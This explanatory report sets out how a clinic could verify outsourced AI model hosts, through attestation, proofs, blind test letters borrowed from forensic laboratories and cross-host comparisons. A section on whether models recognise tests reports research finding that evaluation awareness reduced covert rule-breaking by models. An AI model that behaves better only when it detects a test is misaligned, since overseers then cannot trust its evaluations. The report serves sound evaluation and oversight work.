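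Token-DiFR needs a host that lets customers set the seed and uses a known method of choosing tokens. At temperature zero it needs neither, because the model always picks the most likely token, but a dishonest host could serve the genuine model only to customers who request that setting. Karvonen and colleagues tested five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero in November 2025. Groq's and Silicon Flow's results were consistent with the precision they advertised. The other three diverged more, but two of them used an older prompt format that probably explains much of the difference.

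Recomputation also requires the model's weights, so if the model is closed, only its developer or an auditor given access by the developer can do the check.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the calculation's secret inputs. The provider first publishes a commitment, which fixes the model's weights without disclosing them. It can then attach a proof to each reply showing that the committed weights produced it. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting the hardware.

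Until recently, cryptographic proofs took too long to generate for large models. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2024 system, zkLLM, that took 803 seconds to prove each token from a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token reply would have taken more than 18 days.

Proofs now take far less computation. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve in November. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that the system produces proofs for the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick at 110 tokens per second on one H100. If that rate covers both input and output tokens, and a letter and its summary total 1,300 tokens, one GPU could prove a month of the clinic's summaries in about 33 hours.

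A large provider would find this much harder to sustain. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. Song explains that this is relative to the time an ordinary server takes to process the input.

Song also raises the more basic problem that FlashProve's proofs cover a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, whereas providers serve versions that round decimals. On long texts the two versions can produce different tokens, in which case an honest provider can't prove the reply it sent. Song's own system instead checks random samples of the real calculation, but at its default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every reply and still pass. Proving a reply from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU, so the system is far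 from ready for the clinic's models.

### Choosing between them

| Method | What the clinic must trust | Cost | Does it work with secret weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The chip maker and the audited software | Usually a few per cent, but sometimes over 15% | Yes, if the developer vouches for the hash |
| Recomputation | Its own copy of the model and its set-up | One extra pass over each sampled reply, plus a machine that can run the model | No, unless a trusted auditor has the weights |
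| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof | About 70 to 95 times ordinary processing of the input | Yes, if the developer vouches for the commitment |

For the clinic, attestation is the most practical choice if the host offers it and the measurement includes the weights. Recomputation suits an open-weight model on ordinary hardware if the clinic or a contractor can run a copy. If a closed model's developer offers neither attestation nor proofs, the clinic has to rely on the contract and its own tests.

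### What the proof leaves open

All three methods address which weights ran, but none shows that the answer is right. For example, the genuine transcription model can still record a 3 mg dose of warfarin as 8 mg.

The proof can, however, let the clinic rely on its accuracy test results for longer. If the attested weights and software in April have the same hashes as in March, the clinic knows that neither has changed since its March test. It still has to check whether the mix of letters has changed. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, proposes running the test inside protected hardware, so that users can verify that the model answering them is the one that passed. How much this helps depends on the test, since a pass on a public safety benchmark would be weak evidence that the model reads handwritten doses accurately.

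## Blind tests: sending known cases as ordinary work

To measure how accurately the models process its letters, the clinic needs test letters whose correct answers it already knows. If it tells a provider that they are tests, the provider may handle them better than ordinary requests. A blind test reduces this risk by making them look like ordinary work.

### Why announced tests can mislead

Laboratories have known for decades that open tests can overstate their accuracy on routine work. In a 1977 US comparison, organisers mailed some samples openly as tests and disguised others as routine work. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) report in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* that false positives and false negatives were both more frequent on the disguised samples. Laboratories that did acceptably on the open tests often did poorly on identical disguised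 samples, so harder samples can't explain the gap.

In 1985 the US Centers for Disease Control published blind test results for 13 drug-testing laboratories, whose error rates reached 100% on some drugs. *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing* (Davis, Hawks and Blanke, 1988) describes a pilot study in which 50 commercial laboratories received both open and blind urine samples. Although the laboratories had volunteered, they missed more drugs in the blind samples than in the open ones. The researchers had significant difficulty running the blind tests and comparing them with the open ones, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Blind results published in 1989 were better, which suggests that the 1985 figures are a poor guide to drug testing in general.

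Hundl and colleagues give two reasons why announced tests may inflate accuracy. People change their behaviour when they know someone is watching, and staff may handle announced samples differently because they arrive with unusual packaging and paperwork. The tests may also be too easy. Firearms examiners, who compare bullets and cartridge cases to judge whether the same gun fired them, usually get 1% or less wrong on announced tests, but the president of a major test supplier has acknowledged commercial pressure to make the tests easier (Scurich and Albright, 2026, *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*).

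The US Department of Transportation once required large employers to run blind tests on the laboratories that screened their drivers and other safety-critical staff for drugs. Employers had to send about one blind specimen for every 100 real ones. The department dropped the rule in January 2018 to reduce the burden on employers, but the laboratories still had to pass federal inspections and proficiency tests. No comparable body checks how well outside models read referral letters, so the clinic has a stronger reason to run its own blind tests.

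### What Theranos showed its visitors

Theranos, an American company, claimed that it could run fast, accurate tests on a drop of blood from a finger. Its own device, the Edison, only ever ran 12 types of test, as Nguyen (2025) explains in *USA v. Holmes*, the ruling that upheld the fraud convictions of the company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, and its president. Theranos ran its other tests on other manufacturers' machines, so good proficiency results from those machines would not have shown how well the Edison worked.

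US rules require laboratories to test proficiency samples in the same way as patients' samples. According to Courthouse News, *The Wall Street Journal* suggested in 2015 that Theranos had cheated on its proficiency tests. Theranos denied it. The company said in *Theranos wall street journal criticism fda regulation loopholes* (2015) that it had run samples on both its own and commercial machines in February 2014 and got different results, but that the official purpose was only to check the commercial machines. It also argued that organisers often modify proficiency samples, which makes them unsuitable for its technology.

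The official findings about these samples are narrower than the newspaper's allegation. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees American medical laboratories, inspected Theranos in late 2015. It objected to how the company had followed up ungraded proficiency results and did not find the company's response credible, but this was not a finding of cheating. The inspectors also concluded that wider failings in the laboratory put patients in "immediate jeopardy".

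There is firmer evidence that Theranos staged its demonstrations. Nguyen describes how the company took blood from investors and other important guests and let them believe a Theranos device in the room was analysing it. The device was running an empty program, while staff secretly ran some of the samples on other companies' machines. In *Brief for the United States as Appellee*, government lawyers Colthurst, Yelovich and Volkar (2023) add that Holmes deceived regulators in 2013 by leading them along a route that included only other companies' machines. This is the prosecution's account. The tactic resembles one that Cai and colleagues warn about, in which a dishonest AI provider could save the genuine model for test questions.

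### How Houston disguises its cases

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence mainly for the city's police, began a blind testing programme in 2015. It also takes the announced tests that its accreditation requires. Its Quality Division prepares the blind cases. The division is separate from the sections it tests and reports directly to senior management.

Before starting, the team studied the packaging, offences and wording of real submissions. To imitate a drink-driving case, it buys blood with a known alcohol concentration, removes the supplier's label and puts the tubes in a standard police kit. It then completes the form with an invented name, address and driving licence number. The laboratory passes if its reported concentration agrees with the supplier's figure within measurement uncertainty.

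Between September 2015 and December 2018, the team submitted 973 cases. Analysts completed 901 of them in that period and recognised 51 as tests. The 901 include 40 firearms checks that the examiners knew about. Without these, the recognition rate was 5.9% overall and 10.9% in the seized drugs section. An analyst who correctly reports a blind case receives a Starbucks gift card, and one who guesses wrong pays $1. Analysts must also explain what made them suspect the case, so the team can disguise later ones better.

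The laboratory rated all 901 results satisfactory. The few surprises came from mistakes in preparing the cases. In one case, the team had accidentally contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both drugs. Two other cases led the laboratory to change its procedures. In one, a supervisor and an analyst had both overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprint work. An announced test that starts with a sample on the analyst's bench would probably not have exposed that problem.

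Testing the whole process is even more important when part of the work goes elsewhere. Tkachenko, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process*, gave 14 veterinary laboratories a description of dying calves, an image of brain tissue, and samples of brain and liver. The laboratories knew it was a test, but they had to decide what to look for. Thirteen correctly diagnosed lead poisoning. The other also suspected lead, but it sent the lead test to an outside laboratory because of technical problems. The outside laboratory reported 0.24 micrograms of lead per gram of liver, although the organisers had added 16, and the veterinary laboratory wrongly ruled out lead.

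The clinic should likewise send each test letter through the whole pipeline. If it keeps every model's output, it can trace a wrong summary back to the model that caused the error.

### Scoring an answer of "inconclusive"

*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of 51 blind firearms cases in Houston. Examiners never matched items fired from different guns and never ruled out a match between items fired from the same gun. However, 225 of their 558 judgements (40.3%) were inconclusive. The rate was 74% for pairs from different guns, but only 31% for pairs from the same gun.

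The laboratory does not count "inconclusive" as an error, because a damaged bullet may not carry enough marks for a definite answer. It had also deliberately chosen some difficult items. This scoring rule is reasonable for individual cases, but an examiner who answered "inconclusive" every time would have no errors.

In an announced test in 2023, the error rate depended heavily on the scoring rule. Examiners compared several bullets with samples from a known gun that had fired none of them. Scurich and Albright exclude one bullet that was easy to rule out and calculate that 19.2% of the remaining answers were false matches. Almost half were inconclusive. The table gives the error rate under each scoring rule.

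| Treatment of "inconclusive" | Houston's blind cases | Announced test of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as acceptable | 0% | 19% |
| Leave it out of the total | 0% | Over a third |
| Count it as wrong | 40% | 68% |

The two columns cover different evidence, so comparing them does not show that blind examiners are more accurate. The 2023 result shows that people can do badly even when they know they are being tested. Some participants had assumed that at least one bullet must match. The clinic could create a similar problem by sending its checking model only faulty summaries, because a model that flagged everything would score 100%. The test should include correct summaries too.

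For transcription, the equivalent of "inconclusive" is a mark showing that the model could not read a digit. The clinic should decide in advance which digits a careful reader can make out. Marking an illegible digit as unclear is then correct, and guessing it is an error even if the guess is right. Marking a legible digit as unclear is a separate outcome, because it takes staff time but doesn't mislead anyone.

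Suppose the model gets 180 of 200 letters right, makes errors in 6 and unnecessarily marks a digit as unclear in 14. The clinic should report an error rate of 3% and an unnecessary referral rate of 7%. If it reported only the errors, a new version that marked half of all letters as unclear might look like an improvement.

### Writing and sending the test letters

The person who writes the test letters should not have built the pipeline or chosen its suppliers, since someone who did either might unconsciously avoid cases that would embarrass them. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like Houston's needs at least two full-time staff, but the clinic's would be smaller. If each letter takes 20 minutes to write and check, 100 letters a month would take about 33 hours.

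The writer should start by checking how many real letters are handwritten, how long the letters are, how many medicines they list and how often a page is crooked or faint. The test letters should have a similar mix. Houston's experience suggests some details that could reveal that a letter is a test.

| What gave a Houston case away | Equivalent at the clinic | What to do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually neat handwriting on forms | Clean, evenly typed letters | Have several people write them, then use the clinic's own scanner |
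| Consecutive case numbers in one batch | Consecutive patient numbers sent together | Spread the letters over the month |
| Almost identical results from the same drug sample | The same letter sent twice | Send each letter to a provider only once |
| The Quality Division's name in the evidence record | A separate account or a file name containing "test" | Use the same account, software and instructions as for real letters |
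| A gun from the laboratory's own collection | A letter copied from a public collection | Write new letters |

The clinic also has to settle the correct answers before it sends a letter. The writer knows which dose they intended, but a scan may make a 3 look like an 8. Two other people should therefore read the scan without seeing the intended answer or each other's. Scurich and Albright cite a study of firearms casework in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner didn't know the first one's conclusion. For summaries, the writer can list the facts that must appear, such as an allergy, and the mistakes that would count as failures.

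The clinic also needs to fix the pass mark in advance. Master (2021), in *Supplement to Expert Report of Stephen Master, MD, PhD, FCAP, FAACC*, written for the prosecution in the Theranos case, criticises Theranos for adding only one unit of a test's random variation to its average error when checking that the total stayed within the allowed limit. The usual rule adds two. If 15 tests only just met Theranos's standard, Master would expect two or three to fail each round of proficiency testing. The clinic should base its pass mark on its error budget rather than on what its current model can achieve.

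### Keeping invented patients out of real care

A convincing test letter could lead staff to book an appointment for somebody who doesn't exist. Worse, an invented name and date of birth might match a real patient, whose record would then show the wrong medicine.

Houston's forensic laboratory faced a similar risk with police databases. It entered staff members' fingerprints into the local database under false names and submitted them only in cases of property or non-violent crime, for which its examiners search only the local database. For DNA, analysts compare profiles with an internal list of staff and purchased samples, which stops test profiles from entering the national database. The laboratory also tells the police officer named on a request about the test case, because an analyst who phoned with a question might otherwise learn that the officer had never heard of it.

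The clinic can adapt these precautions in four ways.

1. Check every invented patient against the clinic's records before sending the letter. Patient numbers should look valid but belong to nobody.
2. Keep a private list of the invented patients. After the last model has finished, the clinic's software should compare each output with the list and divert test cases before they reach the booking system or a specialist. The list should never go to a provider.
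3. Identify test cases by an internal number that the clinic attaches to each scan, as well as by name. A model that misreads a name could otherwise let a test case through.
4. Ask a few family doctors for permission to use their names, and tell them when a test letter is in progress.

Every day, someone should confirm that the number of test cases diverted equals the number sent. If one is missing, staff need to find it before anyone acts on it. If a model in the pipeline can send emails or order medicines, harm could occur before the final output exists, so the clinic would have to block the action itself while returning a realistic reply to the model.

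The clinic should retire each letter after using it with a provider. It should also retire any unused letter that has become public or describes a form that family doctors no longer use. If the clinic sends a provider a failed case as part of a complaint, that case is no longer secret, and the clinic should retire close copies of it too. It can keep a separate set of fixed letters for detecting drift, but should not treat those as blind tests.

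### How many letters are enough

The first calculation covers a test in which the pipeline makes no mistakes. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* letters is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If the clinic found no errors in 300 letters, it could say with 95% confidence that its error rate on letters like these is below about 1%. A single error would raise that upper bound to about 1.6%. To support the stricter budget of 0.1% for potentially harmful errors, the clinic would need about 3,000 letters with no such error, which would take two and a half years at 100 test letters a month.

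The clinic may instead want to know whether an error rate that should be 2% has risen to 5%. Suppose it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. With *p*<sub>0</sub> = 0.02 and *p*<sub>1</sub> = 0.05, the normal approximation gives

*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)) + 0.842 × √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>))) / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>)]².

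The normal distribution values for 5% and 80% are 1.645 and 0.842. The two square roots are 0.140 and 0.218, so the expression in square brackets is about 13.8, and *n* is about 190.

If the clinic sends one blind letter for every 100 real ones, it will have sent 190 blind letters in about two months. With 200 blind letters, it could investigate whenever eight or more are wrong. An exact calculation gives a 4.9% chance of an investigation if the true error rate is 2%, and a 79% chance if it is 5%.

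Two months is a long delay, because the pipeline would process 20,000 real letters in that time. Houston aims to make blind tests 5% of its casework. At that rate, the clinic would send 500 test letters a month and reach 190 in less than two weeks, but writing them would take five times as much work each month.

An overall error rate can also hide a problem with one kind of letter. If a fifth of the 200 test letters are handwritten, the clinic has only 40 of them, and even with no errors in those 40, the upper bound on the error rate for handwritten letters would be about 7%. The clinic could make half the test letters handwritten, then weight the error rates for handwritten and other letters by their real shares, as in the error budget.

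These calculations assume that each letter is a separate piece of evidence. Ten versions of one letter with different names would probably pass or fail together, so they provide less evidence than ten independently written letters.

The checking model needs extra tests because few ordinary summaries contain errors. The clinic estimated earlier that only about 12 of 200 would be wrong. Because the clinic assembles the checker's requests, it can secretly replace some correct summaries with faulty ones. If the checker catches 70 of 100 planted errors, the 95% range for its catch rate is roughly 61% to 79%. The planted errors should resemble the summary model's real mistakes, since obvious ones would make the checker look better than it is.

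### Whether models recognise tests

Even if the provider's staff can't tell a disguised test from ordinary work, the model may be able to. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Given one test and one real case, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for chance. Models and humans both found tests easier to spot when the transcripts showed an agent using tools. Newer models may be better at spotting tests than those in the study.

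Recognising a test matters most if it changes the model's behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, in two OpenAI models. They found causal evidence that awareness of being evaluated reduced covert actions and that lack of awareness increased them. A safety test that a model recognises may therefore make the model look safer than it is.

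This is weak evidence about transcription, because misreading a dose doesn't involve choosing to break a rule. For the clinic's first model, the greater risk is probably that its provider gives recognisable tests special treatment. Test awareness could matter more for the checking model if it sometimes approves a summary without comparing every fact, and does so less often when a case looks like a test.

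To measure how well its disguise works, the clinic could mix 50 test letters with 50 real ones and ask a colleague who hasn't seen them to tell them apart. It could also use a model on its own computers, but not the provider under test, which would then see which letters the clinic was asking about. If either sorter does clearly better than chance, the clinic should ask what gave the test letters away, as Houston does. If neither does, that is encouraging, but a provider can see things the sorters can't, such as the timing of requests.

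### Replaying real letters

The clinic could avoid many of these clues by resending real letters from its archive after establishing the correct answers. These letters have authentic handwriting, abbreviations and mistakes, as well as combinations of problems that someone inventing a letter might never think of.

A provider that kept the original request could notice an exact replay, so it is better to use letters the provider has not processed. Changing the patient's name protects privacy, but clumsy editing could leave visible marks on the scan. If the clinic keeps the real name, the same safeguards as before must cover the patient's data, and the clinic must divert the output so that nobody books a second appointment. Old letters may also lack new medicines or changes in referral forms.

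Establishing the correct answer is also harder. Nobody at the clinic wrote the letter, so staff may have to phone the family doctor about an unclear dose. If they discard every letter on which two readers disagree, they will remove the hardest cases and make the pipeline look more accurate than it is.

For some of its tests, the clinic can avoid replay by choosing real letters at random after the models have processed them, then having staff read the scans without seeing the outputs. The provider can't recognise these tests because they were ordinary requests. This method gives the best estimate of the everyday error rate, but the sample may include very few rare dangers, such as a tenfold overdose or an allergy mentioned only on the last page, and invented letters are better for testing those. Of 100 checks a month, the clinic might use 70 real letters and 30 invented ones, and report the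 two results separately.

Replay works less well for agents that take several actions. A recorded conversation is realistic only until the agent does something the original agent didn't, such as asking for a missing test result. From then on, the operator has to invent the replies, and the agent may notice if they don't fit.

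## Comparing several providers on the same cases

A blind test might show that a host's copy of the extraction model makes an error in one letter in eight, but not whether the cause is the model itself or the way the host runs it. If the clinic sends the same letters to other hosts of the same model and they make errors in only one letter in 33, the model is probably not the cause. Laboratories call this comparison a round-robin study.

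### How a round-robin study works

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2023) sets requirements for organisations that run proficiency tests, which rely on comparisons of this kind. Before starting, the organiser must set the conditions and write a plan that covers the statistical analysis, the origin of the assigned values and the precautions against collusion.

The clinic should give every host the same scans, instructions, output format, temperature and limit on reply length, because small differences can distort the results. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the scaffold, the software that supplies a model with prompts, settings and tools, changed scores on a coding test by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of government AI institutes called NAAIMES, recommends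 always using the same scoring rules but allows evaluators to adapt prompts to see the best each model can do. The clinic is comparing hosts that all claim to run the same model, so it should keep the prompts fixed too.

The study needs correct answers for each letter and an assigned value for the whole set. The clinic establishes each letter's correct name, medicines and doses as it does for blind tests. The assigned value is the score the model should achieve on the set when a host runs it properly. This may be below 100%, because the model itself may misread some letters.

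### Scoring six hosts

Suppose the clinic sends 200 letters to six hosts of an open-weight extraction model. It counts a letter as right only if every medicine and dose is correct. A reference copy, set up according to the developer's instructions, scores 0.97, and the clinic uses this as the assigned value. It also chooses an allowed standard deviation of 0.02, based on how large a difference would matter to its error budget. Each host's *z*-score is

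*z* = (host's score − assigned value) / allowed standard deviation.

By convention, a result is acceptable if *z* is between −2 and 2. In either direction, a value between 2 and 3 is a warning, and a value of 3 or more requires action. If results followed a normal distribution with the allowed spread, about 5% would fall beyond 2 and 0.3% beyond 3.

| Host | Letters right | Score | *z* | Result |
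|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 195 | 0.975 | 0.25 | Acceptable |
| B | 194 | 0.970 | 0 | Acceptable |
| C | 193 | 0.965 | −0.25 | Acceptable |
| D | 192 | 0.960 | −0.5 | Acceptable |
| E | 185 | 0.925 | −2.25 | Warning |
| F | 176 | 0.880 | −4.5 | Action |

For host F, the calculation is (0.88 − 0.97) / 0.02 = −4.5, so the gap is large enough to matter, but the clinic still has to check that it isn't sampling noise. On 200 letters, the score of a host with a true accuracy of 0.97 has a standard error of √(0.97 × 0.03 / 200) = 0.012. Host F is more than seven standard errors below the assigned value, so sampling noise is very unlikely to explain the gap.

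With only 50 letters, the standard error would be 0.024, which is larger than the allowed standard deviation. A host with a true accuracy of 0.97 would then have a 6% chance of getting at least a warning. Among six such hosts, the chance that at least one got a warning would be about one in three.

Because all the hosts process the same letters, the clinic can also look at the letters that only one of host F and the reference copy got right. Suppose the reference copy alone is right on 20 letters and host F alone on 2. If the two were equally accurate, each of these 22 letters would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 8,000 comparisons.

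The assigned value is uncertain too, because it comes from the same 200 letters. ISO/IEC's standard allows for this by adding the uncertainty to the bottom of the formula:

*z*′ = (0.88 − 0.97) / √(0.02² + 0.012²) = −3.9.

Host F still needs attention. The correction is cautious here because a difficult set of letters would lower both scores. Organisers can usually skip the correction if the uncertainty is at most 0.3 times the allowed standard deviation, which is 0.006 in this example. The clinic would need about 800 letters to reach that level.

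### Averages that a bad host can't distort

If the clinic has no reference copy, it can calculate the assigned value and the spread from the hosts' scores. The ordinary mean and standard deviation work badly for this because host F's poor score lowers the mean and widens the spread. The six scores have a mean of 0.946 and a standard deviation of 0.037, which would give host F an acceptable *z* of −1.8.

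ISO 13528, the companion standard on statistics, recommends robust methods, which limit the influence of extreme results without removing them. The simplest method uses medians. The median score is 0.9625, and the median distance from it is 0.010. Multiplying that distance by 1.483 gives 0.0148, which is comparable to an ordinary standard deviation. Host F's *z* is now −5.6 and host E's is −2.5. But six results are too few for a reliable estimate of the spread, so the clinic would do better to keep its fixed value of 0.02.

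### Separating the host from ordinary variation

Laboratories distinguish two kinds of variation. Repeatability is how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats a measurement under the same conditions. Reproducibility is how closely results agree between laboratories. Suppose that reruns of the same letters at one host have a standard deviation of 0.006, compared with 0.037 across the six hosts. The squares of standard deviations add up, so the variation due to the choice of host is

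√(0.037² − 0.006²) = 0.0365.

The choice of host accounts for about 97% of the variance, so switching hosts could help a lot. Switching would achieve little if reruns at one host varied almost as much as results from different hosts.

Reruns conflict with the advice to send each blind test letter to a provider only once. Organisers of laboratory tests sometimes avoid identical repeats by sending two samples with slightly different levels of the same substance. The clinic could write its letters in pairs, with similar handwriting and equally long lists of medicines but different patients and doses. Some of the difference in results within a pair would then come from the letters rather than the provider. Alternatively, the clinic could measure repeatability with the fixed letters it keeps for detecting drift.

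### How Moonshot AI compares hosts of its Kimi models

Moonshot AI runs a comparison of this kind for its open-weight Kimi models. After it released Kimi K2, users reported problems with the model's tool calls. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* gives results from November 2025 for two versions of the model. The company sent each provider 4,000 requests and compared the replies with those of its own service.

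Schema accuracy is the share of a host's tool calls that follow the required format. Trigger similarity measures whether the host calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot AI's service. It combines precision (the share of the host's calls that the official service also made) with recall (the share of the official service's calls that the host also made):

*F*1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

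Moonshot AI also reran its own service to measure repeatability. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the official service averaged only 76%, so Moonshot AI accepts hosts that score above 73%. For Kimi K2 0905, the average was 84% and the threshold is 80%.

| | Kimi K2 Thinking | Kimi K2 0905 |
|---|---|---|
| Services and set-ups compared with the official one | 14 | 15 |
| Below the trigger threshold | Novita AI (72.22%), Chutes (68.10%) | Groq (69.52%), Nebius (50.60%) |
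| Perfect schema accuracy | 2 | 6 |
| Lowest schema accuracy | 83.05% (Chutes) | 71.96% (Together) |

A host's result for one model may not apply to another. All of Novita AI's tool calls for Kimi K2 0905 had the right format, but the host narrowly missed the trigger threshold for Kimi K2 Thinking. A host can also do well on only one of the two measures. All of Groq's calls had the right format, but Groq often called tools on different requests from the official service.

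Trigger scores are easy to misread. The official service called a tool on 1,958 of the 4,000 requests to Kimi K2 Thinking, so a host that called one on every request would have 49% precision and 100% recall, giving it a score of 66%. Chutes made 3,657 calls and scored 68%, so it barely distinguished between requests.

### The broader checks of 2026

In April 2026, Moonshot AI released a wider set of tests, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, with its Kimi K2.6 model. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users had reported odd benchmark scores since the release of Kimi K2 Thinking. Many of these scores came from wrong settings, so the company made its service enforce the right ones. It then found a large gap between its own service and another company's on one benchmark, and further tests showed that such differences were widespread. The company worried that users could not tell whether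 poor results came from the model itself or from the way a provider ran it.

| Check | Fault it can expose | Official score |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | The host accepts settings it should reject | – |
| OCRBench | Failures in reading text from images | 91.0% |
| MMMU Pro | Faulty preparation of images | 78.8% |
| AIME 2025 | Compression or memory faults that appear only in long answers | 98.4% |
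| Tool calls | Calls at the wrong time or in the wrong format | – |
| SWE-Bench | Problems in long coding tasks | – |

EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* describes an adaptation of the first check. In each mode, the tool sends one plain request, five requests with permitted settings, and five with forbidden ones, such as a wrong temperature. A host passes if it accepts the permitted values and explicitly rejects the forbidden ones. A timeout doesn't count as a rejection, so an unreliable host can't pass by failing to answer.

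Moonshot AI ran the full set in about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. The clinic wouldn't need all of it. To check its transcription model, the clinic could start with OCRBench, a five-minute image test, and then send its own handwritten letters.

### Three faults in the vLLM set-up

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces one bad result to its causes. vLLM is open-source software for running models. An engineer used it to run Kimi K2 0905 and got only 218 valid tool calls from the test set, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot AI's service. The investigation found three faults.

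1. Kimi K2 needs a marker at the end of the prompt that opens the model's turn. For security reasons, vLLM passed on only those options that the model's files explicitly declared, and the files didn't declare the option that adds this marker. Without it, the model often continued the conversation in plain text instead of calling a tool.
2. vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and Kimi's template then inserted the list's code into the prompt as if it were text.
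3. The model sometimes labelled a tool call in an unexpected format, usually because earlier messages contained such labels. vLLM then discarded the whole call. Moonshot AI's service corrects the earlier labels before the model sees them.

Moonshot AI corrected its files to fix the first two faults, which also made the third less common. The engineer also proposed changes to vLLM. Valid tool calls then rose to 1,007 out of 1,325 attempts. In some of the remaining failures, the model called tools that were not included in the request. Moonshot AI's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model to the available tools, but vLLM had no equivalent.

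None of these faults involved the model's weights, so an attestation of the weights would not have detected them. The investigation also shows why a low score is a poor basis for accusing a host of cheating, since part of the problem was in files the developer itself had published.

### Can a developer judge its competitors?

Moonshot AI has a conflict of interest because it organises the comparison, supplies the reference answers and sells a service that competes with the hosts it scores. Its newsletter *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) presents the comparison alongside a claim that the company's official service delivers a "major performance boost" for tool calls. ISO/IEC's standard requires organisers to identify threats to their impartiality and to eliminate or minimise them.

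The scoring also favours Moonshot AI's service in a less obvious way, because the Enforcer and the label correction belong to that service and aren't part of the published weights. A host could therefore run the weights as released and still get a lower score. That difference matters to a customer who needs working tool calls, but it reflects the service around the model and doesn't show whether the host altered the model.

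Hosts can also prepare for the tests. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes a public set of 2,000 requests with the official answers, half of the full test set. If a host did much better on the public half than on the unpublished half, it might be giving known requests special treatment, but outsiders can't make this comparison. Some preparation also helps customers, such as when a host corrects its prompt format to pass.

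These objections are good reasons to check the results elsewhere, but the results still have some value. Anyone can rerun the public tests. In the Kimi K2 0905 comparison, five outside hosts matched the official service's perfect schema accuracy. Moonshot AI also has a reason to want other hosts to do well, because badly run copies damage its models' reputation.

An independent organiser avoids the most direct conflict of interest. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* describes how the company runs a fixed set of tests on each host and uses its own installation of the model as the reference. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* reports 11 hosts at 95% to 101% of the reference score. Moonshot AI's own service was at 100%, and four other hosts matched or slightly exceeded it.

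Differences between hosts have sometimes been much larger. In August 2025, Willison reproduced results for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, whose scores on a mathematics test ranged from 36.7% to 93.3% depending on the host. The lowest score came from a company that advertises highly compressed models, and the next lowest was 80%. The two comparisons used different models and tests, so they don't prove that hosts have improved.

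Operators can also use such measurements to route requests. The blogger Chaudhary describes OpenRouter's Exacto option, which sends requests only to hosts that score near the top on tool-calling accuracy and pass some other checks. The clinic would have to check whether the option covers its model, and tool-calling accuracy is a poor measure of how well a host reads scans.

### When the testers themselves differ

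A round-robin study can also compare testers. In October and November 2024, government institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B on the same public questions. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports their results.

| Team | School mathematics (accuracy) | Reading comprehension (*F*1) |
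|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5% |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3% |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7% |

All three teams gave the model eight worked examples before each mathematics problem and asked it to reason step by step. When their results differed, they shared code and logs and found that their software extracted final answers differently and set different limits on the length of replies. For reading comprehension, they had deliberately written different prompts. The American team asked the model to reason first and spent extra time improving the instructions, while the other two gave only basic instructions.

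If the American result were the assigned value and the allowed standard deviation were two percentage points, Singapore's first mathematics score would have a *z* of about −3.3, which would call for action even though the model was fine. The clinic should therefore read some of the replies it marked wrong before it blames host F. Its scoring program might accept "3 mg" but reject "3mg", or host F might be cutting off long replies.

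The second exercise, in February 2025, covered Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages. Its aims included comparing automated graders with human ones and checking whether the test language changed the results (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Baek and colleagues, 2026) lists participants from nine members of the network: Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK.

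The same nine took part in the third exercise, on agents that use tools. Two models acted as agents and two others judged whether the agents had behaved safely (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the two judges disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were more lenient than the reviewers in most languages. The reviewers could see the judges' verdicts, which may have influenced them, so independent reviewers might have disagreed with the judges more often.

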